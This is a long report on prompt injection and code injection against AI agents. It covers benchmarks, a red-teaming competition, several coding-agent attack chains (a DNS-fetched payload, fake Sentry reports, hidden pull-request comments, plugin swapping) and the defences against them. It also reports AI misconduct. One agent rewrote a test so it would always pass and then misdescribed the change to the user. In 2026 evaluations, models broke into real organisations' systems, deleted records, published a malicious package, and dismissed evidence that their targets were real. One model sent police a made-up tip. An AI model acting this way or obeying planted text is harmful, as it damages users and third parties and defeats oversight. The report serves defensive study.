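- stealing and deleting the user's five largest files, then demanding a ransom

CAISI found that the script task was highly successful and highly dangerous, since a script can start many other attacks. That finding matters more than either average to someone who gives an agent a command line. Data theft succeeded less often, but CAISI warns against ignoring it because the damage would be severe.

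The application determines whether the result for one attempt or for 25 is more relevant. An attacker who can email an agent every day has many chances, while one who posts a comment in a project may get only one chance before a developer notices. Repeating the same text is also a fairly weak strategy, and an attacker who changes the wording after each failure might succeed where all 25 attempts failed.

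### A competition against 13 models

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now two years old, so CAISI's percentages are out of date. More recent evidence comes from a public competition that the security company Gray Swan ran with CAISI, the UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made 271,588 distinct attempts against 13 models. About 3% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded, including at least one against every model.

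An attack usually counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign that anything was wrong. A program checked the action, and a language model rated the reply. The participants knew exactly what action they had to cause and could see the conversation so far, but they controlled only one piece of text.

| Type of agent | Scenarios | Attempts that succeeded |
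|---|---|---|
| Tool use (shopping, health care, finance and similar) | 18 | 4.82% |
| Computer use (screenshots and mouse clicks) | 8 | 3.13% |
| Coding | 15 | 2.51% |

In the coding scenarios, agents worked on copies of real open-source projects with text planted in places such as comments, configuration files and descriptions of proposed changes. Some attacks tried to make the agent run a command, and others tried to make it edit a file. In one successful attack, text in the project's documentation led an agent to rewrite a test so that it would always pass, and the agent told the user that the change made the test more stable. The 2.51% therefore covers both code that runs immediately and code that stays in a project.

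Dziemian and colleagues suggest that coding agents did better because these scenarios came from recordings of real coding sessions and resembled the models' safety training. Participants may also have put less skill or effort into these scenarios, since they were free to choose what to attack. The difference is too uncertain to justify trusting coding agents more than other kinds of agents.

#### Reading the low percentages

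Attack success rates for individual models ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates don't show how much safer agents have become since CAISI measured 57%, because CAISI repeated finished attacks, while the competition counted every attempt, including participants' early drafts. About 60 of the 12,000 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, across 13 of the 37 scenarios, while attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in all 37.

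The low rate doesn't protect a model once somebody has found a working attack. When the researchers repeated successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models they had originally fooled, at least half worked again. The competition's percentages mostly measure how hard it was to find an attack rather than how reliably a known attack works.

The official rates are also lower because an attack counts only if the model's reply hides it. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, nearly twice its official rate, but its reply failed this test in about half of those cases. For Claude Opus 4.5, only about a quarter of such cases passed. If the action is running an untrusted program, an honest explanation afterwards comes too late to prevent it.

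Dziemian and colleagues use too strong a term when they call their rates an "upper limit" on how vulnerable agents are to this kind of attack, because the rates leave out harmful actions that the agent revealed and include drafts that nobody expected to work. They chose the term because participants knew more than most real attackers would. The rates may also be higher because the researchers had asked companies to turn off their filters and most models ran without their extra reasoning.

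#### Attacks that work on other models

After the competition, the researchers tried 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. Attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weakest models, never worked on Claude Opus 4.5 and worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 1% of the time.

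Only 44 of the 2,679 attacks came from Claude Opus 4.5, so the estimates for that model are based on a small sample. The pattern still makes sense, because an attack has to be unusually good to fool a resistant model. If a stronger model resists attacks collected on a cheap, weak one, the tester has learned very little about the stronger model.

Some attacks also needed few changes to work on a new task. One group of 63 nearly identical texts covered 21 of the 41 scenarios and nine models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* suggests that such attacks exploit a shared weakness in how models follow instructions. If so, an application that switches to another model when the first fails may still be vulnerable to the same text.

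Dziemian and colleagues found that a model's general ability, measured by its score on a difficult science test, was only weakly related to its resistance to attack, and the relationship could easily have been due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar science scores, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. How a company trains its models seems to matter more than their general ability.

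In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow planted instructions as agents using leading American models. Some of the hijacked agents downloaded and ran malware in a simulation. But the American models came only from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models also did well in the competition. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the highest rate of successful attacks in the competition, is also American, so a model's country of origin isn't a reliable guide to its security.

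The models in the competition paper date from 2025, and newer ones may do better or worse. Gray Swan has held further rounds, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Gray Swan has also started a bounty for attacks on agents as companies sell them, including the surrounding software. Its results should reflect complete products better than a test of models with their filters switched off.

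### Tests in which the user is the attacker

In the CAISI tests and the competition, the user is honest and an outsider plants the text. Other well-known benchmarks test whether a model will help a user who openly wants something harmful. Their results often appear in discussions of the same risk, but they measure something different.

Meta's interpreter test, from *CYBERSECEVAL 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024), is an early example. It consists of 500 requests for code that would abuse a code interpreter, for instance by breaking out of its sandbox or attacking other computers. Models complied with 13% to 47% of the requests, and 35% on average. A second language model judged whether the code did what the request asked. Nobody ran the code, which made the test safer and cheaper but left open whether the code worked.

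Several figures from these tests need careful reading. The conclusion of *CYBERSECEVAL 2* gives 13% to 47% as the success rate of prompt injection, but that range comes from the interpreter test. The paper's summary gives 26% to 41% for prompt injection. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) reports that Llama 3 405B, one of Meta's own models, wrote malicious code for an interpreter 1% of the time, while *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives 10.4%. Different settings or judges might explain the gap, but it is too large to cite either number alone as the model's compliance rate. The set of requests has also changed, because Inspect Evals' *CyberSecEval_2* removed duplicates from its copy in January 2026.

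*RedCode* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) does run the code. It contains 750 risky pieces of Python and 600 of Bash, a language for shell commands. Each is presented as code, as a short summary and as a detailed description, which makes 4,050 cases. The agent works in a Docker container, and a script then checks what happened, for example by looking for a file the agent was asked to delete. The script records whether the agent refused, tried and failed, or succeeded, so failed attempts aren't counted as refusals.

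Agents were more likely to refuse obviously dangerous operations, such as deleting system files, than code with a subtle security weakness. They were also more willing to act on a description in ordinary language than on the equivalent code. A filter that looks for suspicious code in the user's message would therefore miss some of the most effective requests.

A separate part of RedCode contains 160 requests to write malware. GPT-4 refused 13.8% of them and Claude Opus refused 98.9%. The researchers relied partly on a model to judge whether the malware was complete. In *RedCodeAgent* (2025), a follow-up that searches for attacks automatically, people checked the malware that a judge model had accepted. Most of it was fairly complete, but some was only fragments or outlines.

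| Test | Who wants the harm | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, script task | An outsider | The agent downloads and runs the program |
| Dziemian and colleagues, coding | An outsider | The agent runs a command or edits a file, and usually hides it |
| Bhatt and colleagues, interpreter test | The user | A model judges that the code meets the harmful request |
| Guo and colleagues, risky code | The user | A script finds that the code had its risky effect |

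The tests with a malicious user are relevant to an application like Vanna on a public website. Seven applications in the LLMSmith study ran the researchers' code after a plain request, and a model that refused such requests would have made those attacks harder. But on a developer's own computer, a refusal may just be a nuisance, because the user is entitled to delete files or stop programs there.

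A model that refuses every openly harmful request could still fail CAISI's test, because the planted text doesn't have to mention any harm and can present the program as something the user's task requires. Conversely, a model that obeys its user too readily might still ignore instructions in an email. A developer whose agent serves strangers and also reads outside material needs to test how it handles both harmful requests and planted instructions.

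*CIBER* (Ba, Li and Li, 2026) combined them in one benchmark for agents that write and run code. Requests that described harmful code in words succeeded 62.5% of the time, compared with 48.4% for requests that contained the code itself, which agrees with RedCode's results. The results for planted text are harder to interpret because, with agents that run code automatically, Ba, Li and Li replaced the model's code with their own harmful code. Like NVIDIA's demonstration with PandasAI, this tests the interpreter and its sandbox, not the effect of planted text on the model.

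## Coding agents that follow instructions found in a repository

CAISI tested agents on invented data in a simulated office. In June 2026, Hall and Engelbrecht, two researchers at 0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty programme for AI systems, tried a similar attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine* (2026), they asked whether an attacker who controls only a public repository (a project's files and the record of changes to them) could run code on the computer of anyone who opens it with the agent. They required the attack to work without any malicious code in the repository.

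### A setup error with a ready-made fix

The researchers prepared a repository that looked like an ordinary tool for putting software online. The attack then went as follows:

1. The developer gives Claude Code a link to the repository and asks it to get the project running.
2. Claude Code reads the setup notes and installs the packages they list.
3. It tries to use the program, which stops with an error because nobody has initialised it. The error message includes the command for doing so.
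4. Claude Code runs that command, which starts a setup script.
5. The script fetches a short piece of text from the internet and runs it as a command.
6. That command connects to the attacker's server and gives the attacker a command line on the developer's computer.

The text came through DNS, the internet system that translates names such as example.org into numerical addresses. A DNS entry can also hold free text, which the name's owner can change at any time.

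Through the command line, the attacker could do anything the developer's account could, including installing a backdoor and reading the keys to cloud services and code repositories that many developers keep on their machines. An attacker could reach victims by putting the link in a job advert, a tutorial or a chat message.

Hall and Engelbrecht describe a demonstration and report no real victims.

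### Why scanning the files did not reveal the payload

A repository scanner can inspect only the repository's contents, so it couldn't find a payload that arrived after the script had started. TechRadar's *Agentic coding tools have access to everything they need for this* notes that firewalls also detected only a normal DNS lookup, which computers make constantly.

The attacker could also replace the payload without touching the repository. A clean scan therefore doesn't cover what the script will fetch later, and an investigator who repeats the lookup after an attack may find different text from what ran.

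But Hall and Engelbrecht go too far in claiming that no scanner would ever catch the attack. The payload wasn't in the files, but the setup script contained the line that fetched outside text and ran it. A scanner can flag scripts that do this without knowing what the text will be. It would raise many false alarms, because legitimate installers also download and run programs, but an alarm would at least give the developer a reason to open the script.

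### What the developer saw and approved

The developer saw two lines of output, a message that the platform was initialising and another that the environment was ready. Nothing on the screen showed a connection to another computer, and SecurityWeek points out that the developer never received a notice that the code had run.

Hall and Engelbrecht are less clear about what the developer approved. They write that nobody had to approve a suspicious command, which means either that Claude Code ran the setup command without asking or that it asked and the command looked harmless. They also call the command a "pre-authorised" step, which suggests the developer had given permission in advance. They don't report the model, the permission settings or the number of attempts, so the demonstration shows that the attack can work, but not how often it works or whether the default settings would have interrupted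 it.

Even a developer who had approved the command individually would have seen only its name, not the script's contents or the text the script was about to fetch.

Hall and Engelbrecht don't report a reply from Anthropic or a fixed version. It isn't obvious what Anthropic would have to fix, because Claude Code did what the developer had asked and followed the project's own instructions.

0DIN classes this case as indirect prompt injection, but it fits the definition only loosely because the user did intend the agent to follow the setup notes. A person working by hand might well have typed the same command and let the attacker in. To measure how much the agent adds to the danger, an experimenter could give the repository to developers with and without an agent and count how many in each group run the command before reading the script. The agent probably increases the danger because it removes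 the moment when a person might stop and look.

The model also wrote very little of the harmful code. It copied one command from an error message, and the attacker supplied the rest, much as in CAISI's test with the untrusted program.

### Agentjacking: a fake error report

Attackers can also plant text outside the repository. Many websites use a service called Sentry to collect reports of errors in visitors' browsers. A developer can connect a coding agent to Sentry through an MCP server and ask the agent to fix the reported errors. Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) describes agentjacking, the company's name for an attack on this setup.

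Anyone on the internet could plant the text. A visitor's browser needs a credential to send error reports to Sentry, so the website includes one in its public code. Sentry considers this safe because the credential only allows sending reports, not reading them. An attacker can copy the credential and send a fake error report with a section that imitates Sentry's advice on fixing the error. The agent reads the advice and runs the package it recommends with the developer's permissions.

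Making the credential secret would stop the attack, but it would also stop real browsers from reporting errors. Tenet attributes the problem both to a limitation of models that nobody can patch and to an architectural flaw in the connection between Sentry and the agent. The architectural flaw can be fixed, because whoever connects the two can decide whether an agent that reads strangers' error reports may also install software.

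#### A demonstration on real organisations' machines

Tenet found 2,388 organisations to which an attacker could send a fake report. Forkast says Tenet identified them by passive reconnaissance. The figure doesn't show how many of them let a coding agent read the reports.

The number of agents that ran the code is much smaller. Tenet reports that more than 100 agents acted on the planted errors, and that it confirmed this at organisations ranging from independent developers to a Fortune 500 company. Hackread's *Agentjacking* gives the total as more than 100 companies, but Tenet's wording is safer because several agents may belong to one company.

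Agents at real organisations ran a stranger's test package, so this wasn't purely a laboratory demonstration. It wasn't a criminal attack either, because Tenet controlled the package. Tenet calls the work controlled testing, but an organisation that hadn't agreed to take part would have had no control over what ran on its machines.

#### How often does the attack work?

According to Forkast, agentjacking succeeded against Claude Code 85% of the time in Tenet's controlled tests. Tenet later demonstrated a related attack, called Ghostjacking, at the DEF CON security conference in August 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *"Ghostjacking" Exploits AI Agents' Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls*, that attack worked against Claude Code in nine out of ten attempts, on a set-up recommended by the network company Cloudflare.

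Ten attempts are too few to estimate the success rate precisely. If the attempts were independent, nine successes would be consistent with a true rate from about 55% to almost 100%. The result still rules out the possibility that the attack succeeds only rarely.

These rates aren't comparable with the 2.51% for coding scenarios in the Gray Swan competition, which also counted participants' early drafts. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI report their own tests of a new model in a document called a system card. A prompt injection rate in a system card is comparable with Tenet's only if it covers a similar coding task and the card gives the number of attempts the attacker had and the safeguards that were on.

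### Azure DevOps: a comment that only the agent could see

In July 2026, researchers at Manifold Security reported a flaw in how coding agents read Azure DevOps, Microsoft's platform for storing code and managing software projects. The attack began with a pull request, a proposed change that a colleague reviews before it joins the project. *Invisible Ink* (2026) describes a request with an ordinary-looking description and a block of text the browser didn't display.

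The attacker hid the instructions in an HTML comment, which browsers don't display. Microsoft's MCP server passed the whole pull request description to the agent, including the comment. The agent could therefore read instructions that a human reviewer looking at the same pull request would not see.

Planting the text required more access than agentjacking did, because the attacker had to be able to use at least one project on the platform. A contractor or junior employee might have that access. The agent worked with the reviewer's permissions, which could cover many projects. In *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents*, Underhill (2026) reports that when a reviewer asked the agent to examine the change, it accessed a pipeline (an automated process for building and testing software) in a project closed to the attacker. The agent then retrieved confidential pages from that project's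 wiki and posted them on the attacker's pull request.

Security researchers call a program in this position a confused deputy, because an outsider tricks it into using its legitimate powers on the outsider's behalf. The platform's permission checks worked correctly. They confirmed that the reviewer could read the wiki, but had no way to detect that the reviewer had never asked for it.

This proof of concept leaked information. Underhill doesn't report that the agent ran code the attacker chose, so the case demonstrates prompt injection but not code injection. It is still relevant to code injection because an agent that can use pipelines has access to systems built to run programs.

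Microsoft acknowledged the report and assessed its priority. It already had a defence called spotlighting, which marks outside text to help a model tell it from instructions. Microsoft used it in the tools that returned wiki pages and pipeline content, but not in the one that returned pull request descriptions. Adding it there would make the attack harder, though the researchers note that spotlighting doesn't remove the risk. Microsoft could also delete invisible comments before the agent receives the description. The attacker would then have to write the instructions where a human reviewer might notice them.

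### Plugin4Shell: the same damage without steering the model

In all three cases, the attack fails if the model doesn't act on what it reads, but Plugin4Shell, a flaw that three researchers disclosed on 17 September 2026, can succeed even if the model doesn't. AIR Security's *Plugin4Shell*, the discoverers' own account, covers Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI.

These agents accept plugins, extra tools that developers install from an online marketplace. A plugin's owner could replace a harmless version with a malicious one after people have come to trust it. Git identifies each version of the plugin's code by a hash. To prevent the swap, a marketplace can record the hash of the reviewed version, and the agent should install only the version that matches.

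The agents asked Git for the version with the recorded fingerprint but never checked that they received it. An attacker who controlled the plugin's repository could make the request return other code, and the agent would install it as if the reviewer had approved it. The plugin then ran with the developer's permissions.

Plugin4Shell is a flaw in how agents install software. The attack doesn't depend on the model reading anything, so it would work even if the model never followed an outsider's instructions. A test for prompt injection wouldn't detect it. The fix is ordinary programming, since the agent only has to compare the fingerprint of the code it received with the one on record.

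The attack works only if the victim already has the plugin and the attacker controls its repository, so AIR Security's term "zero-click" needs some qualification. Sakis (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, adds that the attack needs no click if automatic updates are on. An attacker could plausibly gain control of a repository, because AIR Security had earlier described 925 add-ons in use whose repositories had been taken over. Those takeovers also cast doubt on the company's claim that Plugin4Shell is the first supply chain vulnerability (a weakness in how software reaches its users) among AI agents. AIR Security sells protection against such attacks, so it benefits if they seem new.

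By 21 September, Anthropic had fixed the flaw in Claude Code 2.1.179 and OpenAI had fixed it in Codex 0.146.0, according to Sakis. GitHub Copilot had no fix, and Gemini CLI would not get one because Google had discontinued it. AIR Security argues that marketplaces can't solve the problem for these users because the missing check belongs in the agent.

| Case | Who could plant the text or code | What the agent could do | Result | Does the model have to act on planted text? |
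|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0DIN | Anyone with a public repository | Run commands as the developer | Demonstration | Yes, though the user had asked for the setup |
| Agentjacking | Anyone who copied a public credential | Run commands as the developer | Test code ran at real organisations | Yes |
| Azure DevOps | Someone with access to one project | Read and post wherever the reviewer could | Demonstration | Yes |
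| Plugin4Shell | Someone in control of a plugin's repository | Install and run plugins as the developer | Disclosure of a flaw | No |

A similar group of flaws involves the Git settings stored with a project, which can name programs for Git to run. The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) reports eight flaws through which a repository received from someone else could run commands in seven coding agents. Four had no fix at publication. A company that tests only how its agent responds to planted sentences would also miss these flaws.

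### Can a developer's approval stop the attack?

Many coding agents can ask for permission before they run a command or use a tool. How much this helps depends on how much of the harm the user can see in the request.

Approval could work well in the Azure DevOps case. A reviewer who has asked for comments on a small change, and then receives a request to open another project's wiki, has an obvious reason to refuse. Underhill recommends human approval for this kind of access. In the agentjacking case, the developer would see an ordinary-looking request to install a package that supposedly fixes an error, and would have to look up who published the package to become suspicious. In the 0DIN case, even a suspicious developer would learn nothing from the name of the setup command.

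Hall and Engelbrecht want agents to show developers what a setup command will do, including the contents of any script it runs and anything the script fetches. Showing the script is easy and would have exposed the line that executed fetched text. The fetched text is harder to show because the agent would have to fetch it before asking for approval, and the attacker could change it before the script fetched it again. The approval would be reliable only if the script then ran the same copy that the developer had read. Even that copy could fetch something else, so no approval screen can list everything a program will do.

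Approval also has more ordinary weaknesses. Someone who has accepted thirty harmless commands in a morning will probably not study the next one closely. An agent in an automated pipeline may have nobody to ask. The code that triggers approval requests can be faulty. Embrace The Red's *Claude Code* describes a flaw, CVE-2025-55284, that let planted text make the agent run commands without approval and leak information from the developer's machine. Anthropic fixed it in June 2025.

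### Permissions that fit the task

Telling the agent to ignore suspicious text does not replace approval. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* reports that agents ran Tenet's code even when instructed to ignore it. Pogorelec's (2026) *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* reports that Amazon's cloud business AWS and the security training organisation SANS regard all instructions to an agent as suggestions and recommend "default-deny", which blocks every action not specifically allowed.

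Limiting the agent's credentials suits the Azure DevOps case best. An agent that reviews a change needs to read one project and write a comment there. If its credentials cover only that project, a hidden instruction to open another project's wiki fails even if the model follows it. But someone has to create narrower credentials for each task, while letting the agent use the reviewer's own account takes no extra work.

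A developer could likewise let an agent that investigates errors read reports and propose changes, but not install packages. The developer would have to run the proposed fix, which is less convenient, but would regain the chance to question it first.

Permissions help less when the task is to set up an unfamiliar project, because the agent has to run the project's code. A list of allowed commands offers little protection, since allowing Python also allows anything that a Python program in the repository can start.

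### A sandbox for unfamiliar code

For the 0DIN attack, a sandbox is the strongest of these defences because it works even if nobody recognises the payload. The developer can have the agent open the repository in a temporary container or virtual machine that holds no passwords, cloud keys or other projects. An attacker who gets a command line there finds only their own repository. If the sandbox also blocks outgoing connections except to the few sites the installation needs, the attacker may not get a command line.

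A sandbox's network rules have to cover DNS as well as web traffic. The 0DIN payload came in through a DNS entry, and the Claude Code flaw from 2025 let data leak out through DNS requests. A sandbox that blocks websites but lets programs look up any domain name would have left both routes open.

Some developers may sandbox only the agent's commands and run the agent itself directly on their computer. A malicious plugin that runs as part of the agent could then be outside the sandbox, so a defence against Plugin4Shell has to sandbox the agent and its plugins together.

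A sandbox would not have stopped the leak in the Azure DevOps case. The agent leaked the wiki through Microsoft's own service, using a connection it needed for the review, and didn't need to touch the reviewer's files. A sandbox gives partial protection against agentjacking. It can protect the developer's computer, but not a key that the developer has placed inside the sandbox for the agent to use.

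A developer who tries out strangers' repositories should start with a sandbox that contains no secrets, and should read the setup script before moving the project out of it. Asking the developer to approve actions is more useful for the few that affect things outside the sandbox, such as publishing code or using a company account, because the developer can judge those from the request alone.

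## The 2026 security tests that reached real systems

In 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of real organisations while AI companies were testing the agents' hacking skills. The testers had told the agents to attack something, and nobody had planted text to mislead the models, so these were not prompt injections. The cases matter because the testers wrongly believed their environment was closed. Anyone who tests for prompt-induced code injection relies on the same belief, since the test may lead a model to write code that should never run outside a sandbox.

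### What the testers assumed

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four tests that reached real systems. Each was a capture-the-flag exercise, built by an outside company called Irregular, in which the model has to break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The models ran without the filters that normally block hacking, because the aim was to measure what the models could do. According to Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the connection to real systems was open because of a misunderstanding with Irregular.

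| What the testers assumed | What was true |
|---|---|
| The model had no internet access, as its prompt stated | It did, in one exercise through the very machines it was supposed to attack |
| The fictional target existed only inside the test | In one exercise, a real company's website had the same name |
| The target would stay available | In one exercise, it shut down after 24 hours, and the model looked for it elsewhere |
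| A closed environment was enough protection | Nothing in the prompt limited where the model could search |

The four cases involved seven runs. In four of those runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the company with the matching name, downloaded user data and deleted records. An internal research model broke into the systems of an unrelated organisation and stopped when it recognised a real company's name. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 also broke into outside systems, after trying and failing to abandon its task.

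The remaining run comes closest to code injection, because a model wrote harmful code that other people's computers then ran. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it before PyPI removed it about an hour later. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages to inspect them, which would make the spread less serious than it sounds. But the model then entered one of those companies' live databases.

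Each run took roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so a person watching the network would have had plenty of time to intervene. Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests live, but generally it only used software to review a sample of the records afterwards.

### How the error came to light

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic, whose routine checks had not found the open connection, began searching its own records two days later. It stopped all its hacking tests the same day and had identified three of the four cases by the next day. The earliest dated from April, so the error had gone unnoticed for about three months.

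On 27 July, Anthropic notified Irregular and the three affected organisations. It reached two of the organisations before publishing its account on 30 July. Neither had noticed the intrusion, so relying on them to raise the alarm would have failed.

Anthropic used an AI agent to search 141,006 runs in which it thought Claude could have got online, but the agent missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff found these in August while collecting records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The missed runs included the Claude Opus 4.6 case from January.

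Anthropic then searched about 481 million records from many kinds of testing and training. A first pass flagged 9.2 million records for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and a Claude model reviewed them. The search found the four known cases again and no others as serious. That is reassuring, although finding cases the company already knew about is an easy test of a search. By 9 September, Anthropic had notified everyone affected and signed an agreement for METR to investigate independently, initially for eight weeks.

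### Other companies, and tests that were online on purpose

Meta confirmed that one of its models had entered another company's systems, as CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026). Google confirmed a similar failure, which The Indian Express covered in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026). Including OpenAI and Anthropic, four large developers have run tests that reached outsiders, so one careless contractor can't fully explain the failures.

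These incidents don't always stem from a false belief about the connection. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test of Mythos 5 in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately turned on internet access, as was its normal practice at the time. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people or organisations. Anthropic's first search found six runs among more than 141,000, a much smaller share. That share doesn't show how often a model with an open connection misbehaves, because the total includes every run in which Claude might have got online, whether or not it did.

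Ordinary websites were also affected. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four kinds of unintended action by Claude, including using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House, notified each agency and judged the effects minimal.

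One of these cases shows how slowly people can learn of a mistake that affects them. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July, it sent Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic found out on 28 September and told the police nine days later, on 7 October, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The police, whose system had marked the tip as spam, called the delay unacceptable.

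Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. The company says it will keep the block until it has confirmed that its security and monitoring reliably catch such behaviour. The drawback is that tests on copied web pages may miss problems that occur only on real ones. This usually matters little for code injection tests, because a harmless marker can show, without an internet connection, that the code ran.

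### A lawsuit and a European inquiry

California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face break-in, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI* (November 2026). Four companies have now publicly described how their tests went wrong, so anyone who runs such a test today would find it harder to argue that a similar failure was unforeseeable.

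By mid-October, the European Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (October 2026). Bloomberg reported on 4 December, as relayed by Reuters, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Since 2 August, the Commission has had the power to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The OpenAI break-in and all four of Anthropic's cases happened before that date, which may give the companies a defence.

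Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption puts this kind of testing beyond the law's reach, The Next Web reports. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Anthropic's testers planned a simulation, but the models had access to the real internet, so the answer may depend on whether regulators consider what the testers intended or what the machines could reach. The second reading seems closer to the purpose of the rule, because the testers' good intentions didn't protect the organisations that the models broke into. It would also make a record of the actual connections valuable evidence for the tester.

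### Instructions and isolation

In July, Anthropic considered its cases closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. The prompt had given the models false information, and it was arguably reasonable for them to believe it. By September, the company had largely abandoned that view.

Its researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results that the model had received during its run, one at a time. The copies classified 79% of these results as signs of a real system. During the run, the model's written reasoning had clearly identified such signs in only about 1% of its actions. The model could recognise the real internet, but it had started from the claim that everything was simulated and dismissed most of the evidence to the contrary. For instance, when security scanners installed its package, it treated them as scripted characters in the exercise.

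The false sentence in the prompt therefore protected no one and made things worse, because it gave the model a reason to treat real companies as part of the test.

To test whether a truthful prompt would have prevented the harm, the researchers replayed the run from several points with small changes. In replays from one point, the model wrote that its target might be real about 11% of the time without added clues that the internet was real, and about 88% of the time with them. Yet it still acted outside the test in about 45% of replays, with or without the clues. A plain statement that the machine was on the public internet worked much better. It stopped the model from publishing its package by the original route, although in 22% of replays the model looked for a simulated way to publish it.

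The researchers also tried a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Its effect faded quickly as the model carried on working:

| Model turns between the reminder and the action | Replays in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

These percentages are approximate because language models graded the results and, in the longer replays, also simulated the systems' responses. The decline is still steep, and the real run was far longer than three turns. Mythos 5 published its package after about 1,400 actions, long after any instruction given only at the start.

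Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) advises the company's testing partners to write limits as instructions, such as telling the model not to use the internet, instead of claiming that there is no internet. This is sensible, because the instruction still applies if the model does have internet access. But a model may not follow the instruction, like the rule in LangChain's template against changing the database, whereas blocking the connection works whatever the model believes.

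Testers still need that block with newer models. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is unsure how well the simulation predicts behaviour on the real internet, but 30% is far too high for a tester to rely on the model to avoid harm.

The tester has to measure the isolation, and Anthropic now asks its partners to verify it before every evaluation. When the company checked its own test environments in August, it found several more configuration errors that models had used, though none had led to a break-in outside those environments. Such errors seem common enough that a tester should expect them.

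A check before the run would probably have caught Anthropic's open connection, but not the break-in by OpenAI's models. Those models had no open route to the internet until they created one during the test by exploiting a previously unknown flaw. A tester has to watch the connections during the test to notice that.

A model's own account of a run is less reliable than network monitoring. Anthropic tried its new monitoring software, which reads a model's reasoning after a run, on the records of the three cases it had studied in depth. The software caught two but missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's repeated claims that everything was simulated led the monitor to the same wrong conclusion.

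## MathGPT: testing a live service, and the permission it takes

The testers in those cases hadn't meant to break into anyone's systems, but in January 2023 a researcher called Ludwig-Ferdinand Stumpp chose to target a live service. It was MathGPT, a public website that used OpenAI's GPT-3 model to answer maths questions. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, records the test step by step.

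MathGPT worked much like LangChain's calculator, but the page showed the generated Python as well as the answer. After trying some questions, Stumpp suspected that the website would run whatever the model wrote.

### How far the test went

Stumpp first got the website to run a line of code that printed a short greeting. The next request produced code that displayed the server's environment variables, the settings that an operating system passes to a program. One of them was the secret key that gave MathGPT access to GPT-3 at its operators' expense. Another request produced an infinite loop. The website stopped responding, and the server eventually restarted, either automatically or because someone restarted it.

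| Step | What it showed | Cost to the operators |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | The website probably ran the model's code | The usual price of the model's answers |
| A greeting | A user could choose what the code did | Almost nothing |
| The environment variables | The code could reach the secret key | A new key |
| An endless loop | Nothing stopped the code in time to keep the website working | An outage |

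When MITRE (2023) announced the case that November, it described an outage only as something an attacker could cause. The step-by-step record leaves little doubt that the outage happened, but doesn't give its length. Anyone with the key could have spent the operators' money, but MITRE doesn't report that Stumpp used the key.

MITRE doesn't mention any permission before the test, though there may have been an agreement that it left out. It does say that Stumpp later reported the attacks to the teams behind MathGPT and Streamlit, the platform the website ran on. MITRE classes the case as an "exercise", but this isn't evidence of permission, because the category includes both Microsoft's tests of its own services and outsiders' tests of other people's products.

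On 3 February, six days after MITRE's date for the test, Willison (2023) quoted Stumpp's public statement about reading the key of "a very well known GPT-3 application". Leaving out the application's name was sensible, since others might have tried the same attack if the flaw was still open.

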